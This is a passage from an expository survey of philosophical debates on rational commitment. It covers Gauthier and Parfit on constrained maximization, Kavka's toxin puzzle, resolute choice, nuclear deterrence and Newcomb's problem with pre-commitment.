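Gauthier objected that the man's crazy behaviour does help him, because it convinces the robber that threats are useless. Parfit's reply, *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, which he finished in 1994, changes the story to remove this benefit. The robber watches the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. This only harms him, but the transfer principle still implies that it is rational, because it results from a state that benefits him.

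Darwall had suggested how Gauthier could avoid this objection. Gauthier's inference concerns dispositions to follow a principle of choice, such as keeping one's agreements, and a drug that makes people behave at random gives them no principle to follow. Gauthier could therefore have agreed that the crazy acts are irrational, but according to Parfit, he maintained that they are rational. Although Darwall's restriction would have made Gauthier's view more plausible, it doesn't answer an example in which the agent follows a clear principle.

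### The threat-ignorer and the coconut

Parfit distinguishes threats from warnings. In both, someone says he will do something unless you comply. Carrying out a warning would be worse only for you, while carrying out a threat would be worse for both of you. A threat-fulfiller always carries out his threats. If nobody can deceive anyone else, he can demand the largest share of any joint profit, or force people to work for him, because they know he would rather ruin everyone than back down.

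The defence against threat-fulfillers is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who never gives in to threats, whatever the consequences. A threat-fulfiller has no reason to threaten such a person, because he would then have to carry out a threat that harms them both. Parfit thinks that if people could all read one another's intentions, they would probably do best to keep their promises and ignore threats.

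He then imagines two such people on a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave makes himself a threat-ignorer, his master sees this, and the threats stop. Suppose freedom is worth 100 to the slave, slavery 10 and death 0, with a 1 percent chance that the master will forget about the change and threaten him again. Becoming a threat-ignorer then has an expected value of 99, compared with 10 for remaining a slave, so it is clearly rational.

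The master does forget. He demands a coconut that the threat-ignorer has just picked and threatens to blow them both up if he doesn't get it. The threat-ignorer knows the threat is real but refuses, as he is disposed to, and they both die. Parfit thinks this refusal is plainly irrational, because it is disastrous for the man who refuses and benefits nobody. But the threat-ignorer acquired his disposition for the same kind of reason as the traveller did. If the transfer principle makes it rational for the traveller to pay the driver, it also makes it rational for the threat-ignorer to refuse.

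At first, Gauthier accepted this conclusion. He later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. The revised principle no longer makes it rational to refuse the coconut, because the threat-ignorer can see that his disposition is about to kill him. Parfit responds with a version in which the man would have obeyed an earlier, fatal order if he had not become a threat-ignorer. A rescue party has also just landed, and he will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. But his disposition has benefited him on balance, so Gauthier's revised principle implies that it is rational to refuse.

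Parfit offers Gauthier a third principle, which requires that the disposition benefit the agent at the time he acts on it. The table shows whether the act is rational under each principle.

| Acting on a disposition is rational if | Paying the driver | Refusing the coconut | Refusing it, if the disposition once saved his life |
|---|---|---|---|
| he reasonably expected to benefit when he acquired it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
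| he has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life better | Yes | No | Yes |
| he has reason to believe that having it makes his life better now | No | No | No |

Only the third principle avoids both disasters, but it no longer justifies paying the driver. Being trustworthy benefited the traveller while the driver was deciding whether to help him. Now that he is home, it only costs him $1,000. The principle would justify paying if he were negotiating another agreement at that moment with someone else who could read his character, but often he isn't.

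Gauthier could reply that a truly trustworthy person cannot break his promise, so it makes no sense to say that he should. Parfit points out that the threat-ignorer might likewise be unable to hand over the coconut, yet we would still think that handing it over was the rational thing to do. The strength of his disposition may excuse him from some kinds of criticism, but it doesn't make his refusal rational.

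The second row comes closest to what many people believe about promises, that someone who has benefited from being trusted should accept the loss when it comes. That belief seems to depend on what we owe the people who trusted us. The threat-ignorer owes his master nothing, and it is hard to see why a past benefit should give him a reason to accept death today.

### Judging a theory by how its followers fare

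Besides his examples, Gauthier gives a general argument. He thinks a theory of rationality should be judged by how well people who accept it do. Since the aim is to do well, and people who accept constrained maximization do better than people who accept the self-interest theory, he concludes that constrained maximization is the better theory.

Kate's example casts doubt on the comparison, because people who accept the self-interest theory may be able to acquire the same useful dispositions. Gauthier could answer that it is often hard to become disposed to do something one believes to be irrational, so the traveller might need to change his beliefs about rationality too. Parfit supposes that the traveller could hire a hypnotist to change them. But the hypnotist would also have to make him forget the treatment, just as a dying man who paid to be convinced he was healthy would have to forget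 why he believed it.

Even if the new belief is useful, it may be false. Shelly Kagan put this objection to Parfit as a dilemma. Suppose the self-interest theory recommends believing that it is rational to keep costly promises. If the theory is true, this belief is false, because the two are incompatible. If the theory is false, its recommendations aren't evidence for anything. Either way, the recommendation doesn't support the belief.

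Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, replies that straightforward and constrained maximization conflict only over strategic choices. Gauthier calls a choice "strategic" if it can affect how others choose, and "parametric" if the agent treats his own behaviour as the only thing that can vary. A person can choose a policy before he deals with anyone, so this choice can be parametric, in which case both theories give the same advice. Straightforward maximization could therefore be the right theory for choosing a policy while constrained maximization is the right theory overall, and using the first to support the second would not be contradictory.

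This answers the dilemma well as Kagan stated it, but it helps the traveller less. Once he is home, the driver has nothing left to decide, so his choice whether to pay can't affect what she does. By Gauthier's definition that choice looks parametric too, and straightforward maximization recommends keeping the money. To avoid this, a defender has to treat everything from the promise to the payment as one strategic interaction. Dean also concedes that resolving the dilemma leaves the more general problem of explaining why it should count against a theory that its followers do badly.

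Parfit uses one of Gauthier's own examples to argue against redefining rational action so that it always benefits us. Gauthier imagined a demon who rewards people for various beliefs about rationality, and he agreed that it could then be rational to hold false ones. If the demon rewarded the belief that only people called Bertie who wear pink bow ties can act rationally, the reward wouldn't make that belief true. Gauthier also accepted that sound reasoning about matters of fact might make us worse off, if someone rewarded bad reasoning, and said that no theory could avoid this. Parfit replies that a theory could easily avoid it by counting any profitable reasoning as sound, but nobody would think that an improvement. If we shouldn't redefine sound reasoning so that it always benefits us, it is unclear why we should redefine rational action that way.

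A stronger point in Gauthier's favor is Dean's observation that the awkward cases for constrained maximization arise only when someone makes a wrong prediction, as the master on the island did when he forgot whom he was dealing with. Straightforward maximization leads to bad results even among people who predict one another perfectly. For example, a driver who judges character perfectly leaves every non-payer in the desert. How much this matters depends on whether a theory of rationality should be tested on ideal agents or on people who sometimes predict wrongly.

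### Choosing a whole course of action

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) gives a different argument for keeping one's word than he had before. He retells the story of Hume's two farmers with himself as the one whose crop ripens first. He plans to sell his farm after the harvest and retire to Florida, so he needn't worry about next year's help or his reputation. He is also a poor liar, and his neighbour will help him only if he sincerely assures her that he will help in return.

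We can apply this argument to the desert case, assuming the driver never misreads anyone. The best outcome for the traveller, worth $1,000,000, is to assure her sincerely that he will pay and then not pay. This could happen if he changed his mind, but he can't plan it, because to give a sincere assurance he has to intend to pay and believe that he will. The best course he can choose as a whole is to give the assurance and honour it, which is worth $999,000. If he gives no sincere assurance, he dies. Gauthier proposes that the traveller's reason for paying is that it is part of the best course he could choose.

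Gauthier is not satisfied by the reply that the selfish traveller does as well as a rational person can in his position, even if someone less rational would get home. A rational person has the same options as anyone else and chooses among them according to her reasons, so being rational doesn't limit what she can do, as a weak voice or a bad leg would. If her reasons are supposed to come from her aim, it is troubling that she can act on them successfully and still expect to achieve her aim less well than she might have. Gauthier concedes, however, that because people deliberate at different times, no account can guarantee that acting on one's reasons will always make one's life go as well as possible.

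Gauthier gave an earlier form of the argument in discussing nuclear deterrence, where he claimed that anyone who accepts a policy can't consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit replies that a policy of being trustworthy succeeds because of the disposition, and that the later acts are unwelcome side effects. The driver stops for the traveller because she sees that he will pay. Once she has stopped, the policy has produced its benefit, so he can be glad he adopted it and still regard paying as irrational.

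Gauthier's 1994 theory at least separates promises from threats, because it now requires that keeping a commitment leave the agent better off than if he had never made it. The traveller easily meets this requirement, since he would have died without his promise. The threat-ignorer doesn't, because keeping his commitment would kill him, and without it he would only have been enslaved. Gauthier therefore gave up his earlier view that it can be rational to carry out a disastrous threat.

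MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* shows a drawback of Gauthier's new test with a variant of the prisoner's dilemma. Your partner moves first, and he will make it 80 percent likely that he cooperates if you make it certain that you will cooperate afterwards, even if he has defected. With the usual payoffs, this commitment has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, compared with 1 for mutual defection. But if he defects, keeping the commitment leaves you with 0, less than the 1 you would have had without it. By Gauthier's new test, it would be irrational to keep the commitment in that case, so you can't sincerely make it, and you lose the expected gain.

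MacIntosh also argues that his objection about dispositions that one can switch off still applies to the new theory. Once the traveller is home, intending to keep the money would benefit him more than intending to pay, so by the theory's own standard he should switch. Dean finds this kind of objection perverse, because if paying is part of the best policy for someone who has just been driven home, the policy can't become wrong merely because the drive has ended.

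The two sides disagree about what made paying the best policy. Dean assesses the policy over the whole series of events, including the payment, and nothing unexpected has happened since that assessment. MacIntosh assesses it again at the traveller's front door, when all its benefits are in the past. Neither assessment contains an arithmetical mistake, so more examples with the same payoffs are unlikely to settle the disagreement.

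### Rational people and rational acts

Darwall traces the disagreement to a more basic question of whether the rational act or the rational person comes first. Parfit starts from an aim and judges everything by how well it serves that aim. He assesses acts and dispositions separately, so a good disposition can lead to bad acts. Gauthier starts from an ideal of the rational person and holds that which acts are rational depends on what such a person would be disposed to choose.

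Moral philosophers have a similar dispute. Some consequentialists hold that the right act is always the one with the best results, even if a good person would be disposed not to do it. Other philosophers start with an account of good character and use it to work out which acts are right.

Seen this way, Kagan's dilemma no longer applies to Gauthier, because he isn't trying to infer the truth of one theory from the advice of its rival. Darwall raises a different problem. Gauthier's ideal person is rational because her dispositions maximize the satisfaction of her preferences, so he judges character by its results, as Parfit does. Darwall asks why results should then determine whether a disposition is rational but not whether an act is. He concludes that the theory may be unstable. People who care most about the aim of satisfying preferences will side with Parfit, and people who think that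 the rational person comes first will want an account of her that doesn't depend on what she gains.

His own suggestion is of the second kind and draws on Immanuel Kant. On this view, rational agents govern themselves by principles, and the right principles are those they would choose for everyone from an impartial standpoint. This could justify keeping one's promise to the driver, but it doesn't help to persuade a selfish traveller, who has no interest in that standpoint, and the self-modification argument was supposed to work even for him.

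Darwall also questions whether Gauthier needs a new theory of rationality. Gauthier measures utility by the agent's present preferences, whatever they are about. If the traveller comes to prefer keeping his word to having an extra $1,000, paying maximizes his utility in the ordinary sense, and the driver can rely on him. This is close to MacIntosh's proposal that constrained maximizers should change their preferences. Such a change doesn't solve the problem for the self-interest theory, because someone who follows that theory asks what will make his life go best, and a present wish to pay doesn't determine that.

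### Policies that the agent never adopted

A driver who predicts correctly nine times in ten will sometimes give a lift to someone who won't pay. If that passenger never became trustworthy, he has no rational disposition that could make paying rational. To conclude that he should pay, a defender of the argument would need a broader principle, that it is rational to do whatever it would have been rational to commit oneself to doing. This principle is far too broad. If someone had offered him a fortune to become disposed to walk home barefoot, it would have been rational for him to commit himself to doing so, but nobody made that offer, so he has no reason to walk home barefoot.

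Some decision theorists avoid the transfer principle and instead change how they evaluate the act itself. Arbital's article describes two versions of what it calls logical decision theory. In timeless decision theory, the traveller considers what would have happened if his decision procedure had led to not paying. The driver would have seen this in his face and left him to die, so he pays. In updateless decision theory, he follows the policy that would have been best before he knew how things would turn out, even after he arrives in town. That policy is also to pay, so he survives under both theories.

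An updateless theorist must specify the earlier point of view from which to compare policies. This is easy in the desert story, because the problem as described starts before the driver makes up her mind. In ordinary life, people have usually learned a great deal about their circumstances before they think about policies, and no earlier moment is the obvious one to choose.

Gauthier's moral theory faces a harder version of this problem. He wants people to comply with terms close to those they would have agreed on in an ideal bargain that never took place. The traveller made a real promise to the driver, and it saved his life. Even if that makes it rational for him to pay her, it doesn't follow that he should keep to an agreement he never made, with people who never relied on him.

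## The toxin puzzle: binding oneself by intention alone

Parfit's traveller made a promise to a driver who relied on it, and some people may think he should pay for that reason alone. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a case with no promise and nobody to let down, where only the agent's intention matters.

An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. Somers (2010), in *Kavka’s toxin puzzle*, quotes the terms in full. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money. The money will be in your account hours before the time to drink, and you are then free to change your mind. Kavka also forbids outside help, such as betting a friend that you will drink, hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or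 arranging to forget the terms.

If the billionaire paid people for drinking, most would accept. If you would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness, drinking would leave you $990,000 better off. Kavka's offer looks even more generous, because you can collect the money without drinking, yet it seems much harder to profit from.

### Why the intention is hard to form

The difficulty arises in four steps:

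1. Tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking won't change that.
2. Drinking will then cost you the equivalent of $10,000 and gain you nothing, so you will have no reason to do it.
3. You know this tonight. If you expect to act on your reasons, you expect not to drink.
4. You can't intend to do something that you expect not to do.

So you can't form the intention, and you don't get the money. Kavka concluded that people can't intend whatever they like, just as they can't believe whatever they like. If someone offered you a fortune to believe that it is raining, you would have a reason to want the belief but no evidence of rain. Likewise, the million gives you a reason to want the intention but no reason to drink the toxin, and people normally form intentions by considering their reasons for acting.

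Somers thinks human psychology is flexible enough to meet the billionaire's terms. You might convince yourself that the billionaire is lying and will force you to drink, or sign a solemn contract with yourself. Somers also points out that people can intend things they don't end up doing. Someone who is hit by a car on the way to dinner still intended to arrive on time. But he also expected to arrive, and the fourth step requires only that you don't expect to fail when you form the intention, so the example doesn't refute it. Somers's tricks work by giving you a false expectation, which is hard to create deliberately if you understand the offer.

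The same four steps apply to anyone who hopes to become a cooperator just by deciding to. Suppose Hume's neighbour tries to resolve to return any help she receives from now on. She can't sincerely do so if she knows that she will have no reason to return the help when the time comes. She can still decide to practise on small favours, or to work among people who reward helpfulness, because she will have reason to do these things when she does them. Doing them may then change her disposition.

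### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen distinguished three ways of choosing when a plan has several stages. A decision tree shows how they differ. A student with an exam tomorrow must decide whether to go to a party tonight. The numbers in the tree are the values she now gives to the outcomes.

- Stay at home: 5
- Go to the party, and then either
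  - leave after an hour: 8
  - stay until the end: 2

She knows that after an hour at the party, she will want to stay until the end.

A myopic chooser picks the plan that looks best now, without asking whether she will carry it out. She goes to the party intending to leave after an hour, but changes her mind there and gets 2. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and considers only plans she expects to carry out. She sees that she would stay until the end if she went, so she stays at home and gets 5. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because she adopted it. She goes, leaves after an hour and gets 8.

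| Type of chooser | Party | Toxin puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 2 | $1,000,000 |
| Sophisticated | 5 | $0 |
| Resolute | 8 | $990,000 |

The myopic chooser does best in the toxin puzzle. At midnight, drinking the toxin seems to her the most profitable plan, so she sincerely intends to drink it. The next day she reconsiders and pours it away. This works only because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. If the billionaire repeated the offer, she might expect to change her mind again and so be unable to form the intention that earns the money.

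McClennen defends resolute choice by arguing that resolute people do better by their own standards. The resolute chooser gets more than the sophisticated one in both cases, without needing a device to bind her. But she needs a stronger resolve for the toxin than for the party. At the party, she resists a preference that she did not have in the afternoon and will not have in the morning. In the toxin puzzle, her preferences don't change. Even at midnight, she would rather have the million and not drink than have it and drink.

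### Bratman on when to keep an intention

The American philosopher Michael Bratman used this difference to argue that a rational person can resist the party but shouldn't drink the toxin. In his theory, people make plans because they lack the time and information to decide everything on the spot. Verbeek explains that plans serve this purpose only if people don't readily reconsider them. For example, someone who has decided to attend a conference stops thinking about the faculty meeting on the same day unless she learns something new.

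This might seem to favour drinking, since you learn nothing unexpected between midnight and the afternoon. The money arrives as the billionaire said it would. But in "Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention", an essay for a volume in Kavka's memory, Bratman suggested that a planner should also consider how she will see her choice once the plan is over. The student who leaves the party will be glad in the morning that she did, and would have regretted staying. If you drink the toxin, you won't be glad afterwards, because you would have had the million anyway. By the afternoon, you can control only what you do from then on, not whether you had the intention at midnight.

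Bratman's test lends more support to the personal rules that Ainslie studied than to cooperation between strangers. The writer who stays sober is pleased the next day to have done her work. If Hume's neighbour cares only about her own corn and will never need help again, she won't be pleased to have spent a day in someone else's field, so her intention to return the help is as unstable as the intention to drink the toxin.

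### Gauthier's test for commitments

Gauthier thinks you should drink. He imagines you lying on a couch just before midnight with your hands and feet tied, a tube running from the vial to your mouth, and a time lock set to release the toxin the next day. If the billionaire accepted this as an intention to drink, you would have good reason to put up with a miserable night as well as a day's illness for a million dollars. Gauthier argues that it would be better still to just decide to drink, and spend the night in your own bed.

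The comparison shows that the intention is worth having, which Kavka never denied. But a person tied to a couch makes no choice when the toxin arrives, so the comparison doesn't help us decide whether someone who is free to choose should drink it.

Gauthier therefore needs a rule for when to keep a commitment. He considers two simpler rules before settling on his own. The first would require people always to keep their commitments. This is too strict, because someone might promise to meet you tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. The second would require people to keep only the commitments that it was rational to make. This is too lenient. Suppose a buyer offers you $100 for something that you would have sold for $50. His offer was a mistake, so under this rule he could take the object and not pay. If you knew that he reasoned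 this way, you wouldn't sell to him.

Under his own rule, an agent compares keeping the commitment with never having made it. If the object is worth $120 to him, paying $100 leaves him $20 better off than if he had made no offer, so he should pay. Keeping the foolish promise would leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so he may break it. In the toxin puzzle, drinking leaves you $990,000 better off than if you had never formed the intention, so under the rule you should drink. If you accept the rule, you can foresee that you will drink, so you can form the intention.

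Gauthier holds that an action is rational if a good method of deliberation supports it, and that a method is good if using it makes the agent's life go best. This includes the opportunities the method creates, such as being able to give a sincere assurance. A critic will object that a useful rule can still give wrong answers, just as a comforting belief can be false. Gauthier replies that truth is a standard for beliefs that doesn't depend on how we reason, but he sees no similar standard for particular actions. A causal decision theorist would answer that an action's expected effects provide one. Gauthier admits that this view is consistent, but objects that its followers do worse by their own aims.

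### Nuclear deterrence

Kavka had already studied intentions of this kind in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). In his *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, a nation threatens to retaliate if its enemy destroys it in a surprise attack. Retaliation would punish the leaders responsible and stop them from dominating the postwar world. But it would also kill many millions of innocent people and hold back the world's recovery, and the fallout and ash might wipe out humanity.

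Suppose an attack does 100 units of harm and retaliation adds 20. The chance of an attack is 30 percent if a nation's leaders don't intend to retaliate, but only 5 percent if they do. The expected harm is 0.3 × 100 = 30 units without the intention and 0.05 × 120 = 6 units with it, so the leaders have a strong reason to form the intention. Once an attack has happened, however, retaliating raises the harm from 100 to 120. If the leaders know that they won't see any point in retaliating, they seem unable to intend it, as in the toxin puzzle. The case also has a moral version, in which it seems right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

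In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) sets out Kavka's conclusion that the leaders can't be fully rational whatever they do. If they don't form the intention to retaliate, they needlessly risk an attack. If they somehow form it and are then attacked, they must either do something irrational or abandon an intention it was rational to have.

Gauthier originally argued that the leaders should form the intention and, if attacked, retaliate. His 1994 rule rejects retaliation, and he illustrates why with two farmers who share a lane. Suppose your farm lies beyond your neighbor's, and you have been helping him maintain the part of the lane you both use. You propose to stop, because you know that he needs the lane and will maintain it alone if he has to. He threatens to let it fall into disrepair. If you stop anyway and he carries out the threat, he will have no usable lane. Had he made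 no threat, he would have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers. Because carrying out the threat would leave him worse off than never making it, Gauthier's rule forbids him to carry it out, so he can't sincerely threaten you.

An assurance differs from a threat because you are asked to honour it only after it has worked. If your neighbour helps you because you promised to help her, you already have what you wanted from the promise when the time comes to keep it. You are called on to carry out a threat only after it has failed, and by then you have learned that making it was a mistake, however reasonable it seemed at the time.

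The nuclear threat fails Gauthier's test. Retaliation would bring the total harm to 120. Without the threat, the leaders could have expected a harm of 30, and only 100 even if an attack had been certain.

### Commitments that belong to a policy

Gauthier points out that his rule seems to exclude useful but risky assurances. In his example, if your neighbour helps you and you help her in return, there is an 80 percent chance that the result is worth 8 to you and a 20 percent chance that it is worth nothing. Without any help, you get 5. Giving the assurance is worth 6.4 on average, but under the rule you would break your word if you were unlucky, so a neighbour who foresees this won't help you.

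Gauthier answers that an agent can adopt a policy and judge each act by whether the policy as a whole leaves her better off than having no policy. For example, a firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Retaliating may lose money in a particular case, but the firm may still be ahead overall because the policy deters other competitors. The same reasoning applies if your first assurance turns out badly and you expect four more encounters of the same kind. If you honour all five assurances, you can expect 0 + 4 × 6.4 = 25.6 in total, compared with 5 × 5 = 25 without the policy, so by Gauthier's standard it is rational to honour the first.

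This makes a long-term policy of cooperation easier to defend than a single act. A run of bad luck near the end could still leave you worse off than if you had never adopted the policy, and the rule would then require you to stop cooperating. A causal decision theorist would also ask whether breaking your word now would make you lose the later gains. If nobody would find out and your disposition would stay the same, you could break it and still get them.

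Even a policy can't justify what Gauthier calls an "apocalyptic threat", one that would bring disaster on the person who carried it out. No benefit from earlier threats could make up for the disaster, so a rational person would not carry out the threat and therefore can't sincerely make it. Gauthier concedes that such a threat might have saved her. His theory has a milder form of the fault he found in Kavka's, since it sometimes prevents rational people from forming intentions that would benefit them.

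### MacIntosh on retaliation

Some defenders of deterrence might prefer Gauthier's earlier theory, on which an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it was rational to adopt. Vorobej, in *Gauthier on Deterrence*, examined situations in which one nation wants above all not to be attacked and another would attack it if there were no retaliation. As MacIntosh reports his argument, the theory fails by its own standard. The disposition to retaliate is best before an attack but not after one, so an agent who always acts on the best disposition should drop it once attacked and not retaliate. MacIntosh had used the same argument about a constrained maximizer who can switch off her disposition.

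Gauthier had replied that the leaders already considered the possibility of an attack when they chose their disposition, so considering it again would count it twice. MacIntosh thinks this overlooks the fact that the disposition could still deter the enemy when the leaders chose it, but can only cause more deaths after the attack.

MacIntosh nevertheless thinks that it is rational to intend to retaliate and to do so if attacked. He argues that the leaders should change their preferences. At first, they want only to minimize harm. The best way to do this is to come to prefer retaliation if their country is attacked, because the enemy will then be afraid to attack. If deterrence fails, they will most want to retaliate, so retaliating is rational even under the standard theory. Similarly, someone who came to want the experience of being ill could intend to drink the toxin and would then drink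 it willingly.

This solution keeps the principle that a rational act is the one that best satisfies the agent's preferences. But it faces the same doubts as his proposal for constrained maximizers, and the change in preferences is more extreme here, because leaders who care about minimizing harm would have to come to want something that might destroy humanity.

### Whether a past decision gives a reason

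Suppose you did manage to intend to drink. It is now the afternoon, the money is in your account, and the vial is in front of you. A causal decision theorist would say the intention gives you no new reason to drink, because drinking has the same effects as if you had never formed it. You may be inclined to drink, but that inclination is only a fact about you, and you can take it into account or resist it.

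One reply, like Mintoff's defence of constrained maximizers, is that you shouldn't reopen the question because you settled it last night and have learned nothing new. MacIntosh considers this reply in the nuclear case and finds that the leaders have every reason to think again after an attack, because doing so would prevent pointless deaths. If they have made themselves unable to reflect, he doubts that they are still choosing freely and rationally. The toxin case is less extreme, but you have all afternoon to think and a day's illness to avoid. The usual reasons for not reopening a question, such as lack of time or the risk of a last-minute mistake, don't apply.

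Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, explains the authority of decisions in a way that supports this objection. He takes a decision to create what the legal philosopher Joseph Raz called an exclusionary reason, a reason to set aside the other reasons and act as decided. This spares you from deliberating twice, but you may rely on the decision only if you are justified in believing that you would reach the same conclusion if you considered the matter afresh. In the afternoon, you know that you would decide not to drink, so last night's decision has no authority. The decision is just as easy to escape on John Broome's view, which Ferrero discusses. Broome holds that you are inconsistent if you keep an intention and don't act on it, but that you can give it up without being irrational, just by thinking about it for a moment.

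Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, is more sympathetic to resolve. She defines resoluteness as being willing to stick to a plan even if it conflicts with one's present preferences. She surveys the arguments from non-reconsideration and from beneficial methods of deliberation, and suggests that a rational person can be resolute, even though a commitment seems redundant if you prefer to keep it anyway and irrational if you don't. If so, only people who lack resolve need burdensome devices like Gauthier's couch.

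She also suggests that people get conflicting answers about acts and methods of deliberation because they evaluate acts one way and methods another. If we evaluate both as wholes, forming the intention and then drinking is the best complete course available to someone who foresees what they will do, and a method that leads to it is also best. If we instead evaluate both as time passes, not drinking is better in the afternoon, and so is dropping the method that requires drinking. Evaluating both the same way removes the apparent contradiction, but a causal decision theorist will choose the second way and Gauthier the first.

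A causal decision theorist would accept one kind of reason to drink. Ferrero describes "strategic" accounts, on which people keep their decisions partly to preserve a reputation for steadfastness, including in their own eyes. He objects that such reasons have nothing to do with the merits of the original choice and are more like devices for manipulating one's later self. This is no drawback for the self-modification argument. If pouring the toxin away would make you less able to trust your own resolutions, and you value that trust at more than $10,000, drinking has better effects than not drinking. You can foresee this at midnight, so you can intend to drink. You would then earn the million because drinking already benefits you in another way, which is how carry-over is supposed to make cooperation worthwhile.

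## Newcomb's problem known in advance: binding before and after the prediction

Kavka's billionaire rules out bets, hypnotists and convenient forgetting. Newcomb's problem has no such rules, so an agent who hears about it early enough can use any of these means to ensure that she takes only the opaque box. CDT recommends that she bind herself in this way before the prediction, because doing so helps to cause the prediction and, through it, the million. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls this advice uncontroversial.

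### What binding is worth

Suppose again that the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, so that a one-boxer can expect $990,000 and a two-boxer $11,000. Before the prediction, a causal decision theorist should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 for a way to bind herself to take one box. Binding is worthwhile at any accuracy above 50.05 percent.

Binding after the prediction only hurts the agent. She can no longer affect what is in the opaque box, and whether that box is full or empty, she gets $1,000 more if she is free to take both. To benefit from binding, she has to do it before the predictor stops gathering information about her, which may be well before it fills the boxes.

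She may not know whether this moment has passed. Let t be the chance that the prediction is still to come. Binding gains her $979,000 if it is and costs her $1,000 if it isn't, so it is worthwhile if

t × 979,000 > (1 − t) × 1,000

So t must be above 1 in 980. If she thinks there is 1 chance in 500 that the predictor is still studying her, binding has an expected gain of $960. Weber (2016), in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, finds a similar threshold. He treats the problem as a game between an agent and a superior being, in which the agent takes one box or two depending on how probable she thinks a certain order of moves is.

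Binding can be as simple as signing a contract that obliges her to pay a friend $1,001 if she takes both boxes. Taking both would then leave her $1 worse off than taking one, so she takes one. But the contract is useless if she can cancel it for less than $1,000 after the prediction. The predictor would foresee that she would cancel it, just as a partner would foresee that MacIntosh's constrained maximizer will switch off her disposition.

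Whether she can rationally take one box depends on how she bound herself. If she signed the contract, one-boxing is rational even by CDT's standard, because taking both boxes would now cost her more than she would gain. If she trained herself to be a one-boxer, she still chooses freely, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so the choice is irrational by CDT's standard. Schwarz has in mind a stricter kind of binding, which turns her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan. She then makes no decision at the boxes, so a rational agent can end up taking one box even though, in his view, nobody can rationally decide to.

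The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a causal decision theorist can call taking both boxes "conditionally" rational for someone who could have prepared for the problem but didn't, meaning that it is the best act in their circumstances, even if an earlier mistake put them there. An assessment that also considers the mistake may be less favourable.

Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle. He argues that in both, you can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to perform it. You can therefore consistently advise someone to commit herself to taking one box before the prediction and to take both boxes after it. However, in the toxin puzzle you can commit yourself only by forming an intention. An agent who can sign a contract doesn't have to intend an act she will have no reason to perform.

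### "Why ain'cha rich?"

A two-boxer who had no chance to bind herself will probably leave with $1,000. One-boxers ask why causal decision theorists aren't rich if they are so smart. Suppose 100 people take one box, 100 take both, and the predictor is right about 99 in each group. The one-boxers leave with a total of $99,000,000 and the two-boxers with $1,100,000.

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replies that the two-boxers never had a choice about the million. It wasn't there when they chose, because the predictor had reserved the riches "for the irrational". If we compare only people whose opaque boxes had the same contents, those who took both boxes did better. Among those with a full box, the single two-boxer got $1,001,000 and the one-boxers got $1,000,000 each. Among those with an empty box, the two-boxers got $1,000 each and the single one-boxer got nothing.

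Gibbard and Harper had concluded that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards the irrational, irrational people will be rich. Lewis, himself a two-boxer, asks whether one-boxers must accept this too. If they must, the wealth of one-boxers proves nothing to anybody. He tests the idea by imagining that the predictor changes sides and announces that it will leave the million only for people whose choice it expects to be irrational by EDT's standard. There are three possibilities:

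- Suppose it is irrational, under EDT, to take one box. The predictor then leaves the million for people it expects to take one box. Taking one box becomes very good news, so EDT recommends it.
- Suppose it is irrational to take both boxes. The predictor then leaves the million for people it expects to take both, so EDT recommends taking both.
- Suppose the two choices are equally good. The predictor then never leaves the million, and taking both is better by $1,000, so they aren't equally good.

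Each possibility contradicts itself, so the predictor can't make this offer. If an evidential decision theorist can foresee that a choice goes with a large enough reward, that choice is rational by her standard. She can therefore deny that the predictor rewards irrationality, and a causal decision theorist can claim that it does, without either being inconsistent. Lewis regretfully calls the result a standoff.

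His proof assumes that the agent can't see what is in the opaque box. Gibbard and Harper described a version in which both boxes are transparent. EDT then recommends taking both, because an agent who can already see whether the million is there learns nothing more about it from her choice. The predictor foresees this, so evidential decision theorists usually find only $1,000. People who would take one box whatever they saw usually find the million.

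In *Rationality and Success* (2013), Greene calls such cases "open Newcomb problems" and argues that they include the ones that led Gauthier and McClennen to look for new theories of rational choice. Parfit's hitchhiker is in this position once he reaches town, because he can see that he has been rescued, just as a person at the transparent boxes can see the million.

Meacham describes another case, from Arntzenius, in which evidential decision theorists do worse than causal ones. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90 percent chance of winning each. You must bet on every game. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 if they win and loses $2 if they don't, while a bet on the Red Sox gains $2 if they win and loses $1 if they don't. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it.

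A causal decision theorist ignores the predictor's announcement because it has no effect on the game. She always bets on the Yankees, and after nine wins and one loss she is up $7. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if she is going to win, she would rather win $2 than $1, and that if she is going to lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox whatever the predictor announces, and can expect to win once, lose nine times and end up $7 down. If ending up poorer in Newcomb's problem counts against causal decision theory, ending up poorer here seems to count against evidential decision theory too.

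### The Binding Principle

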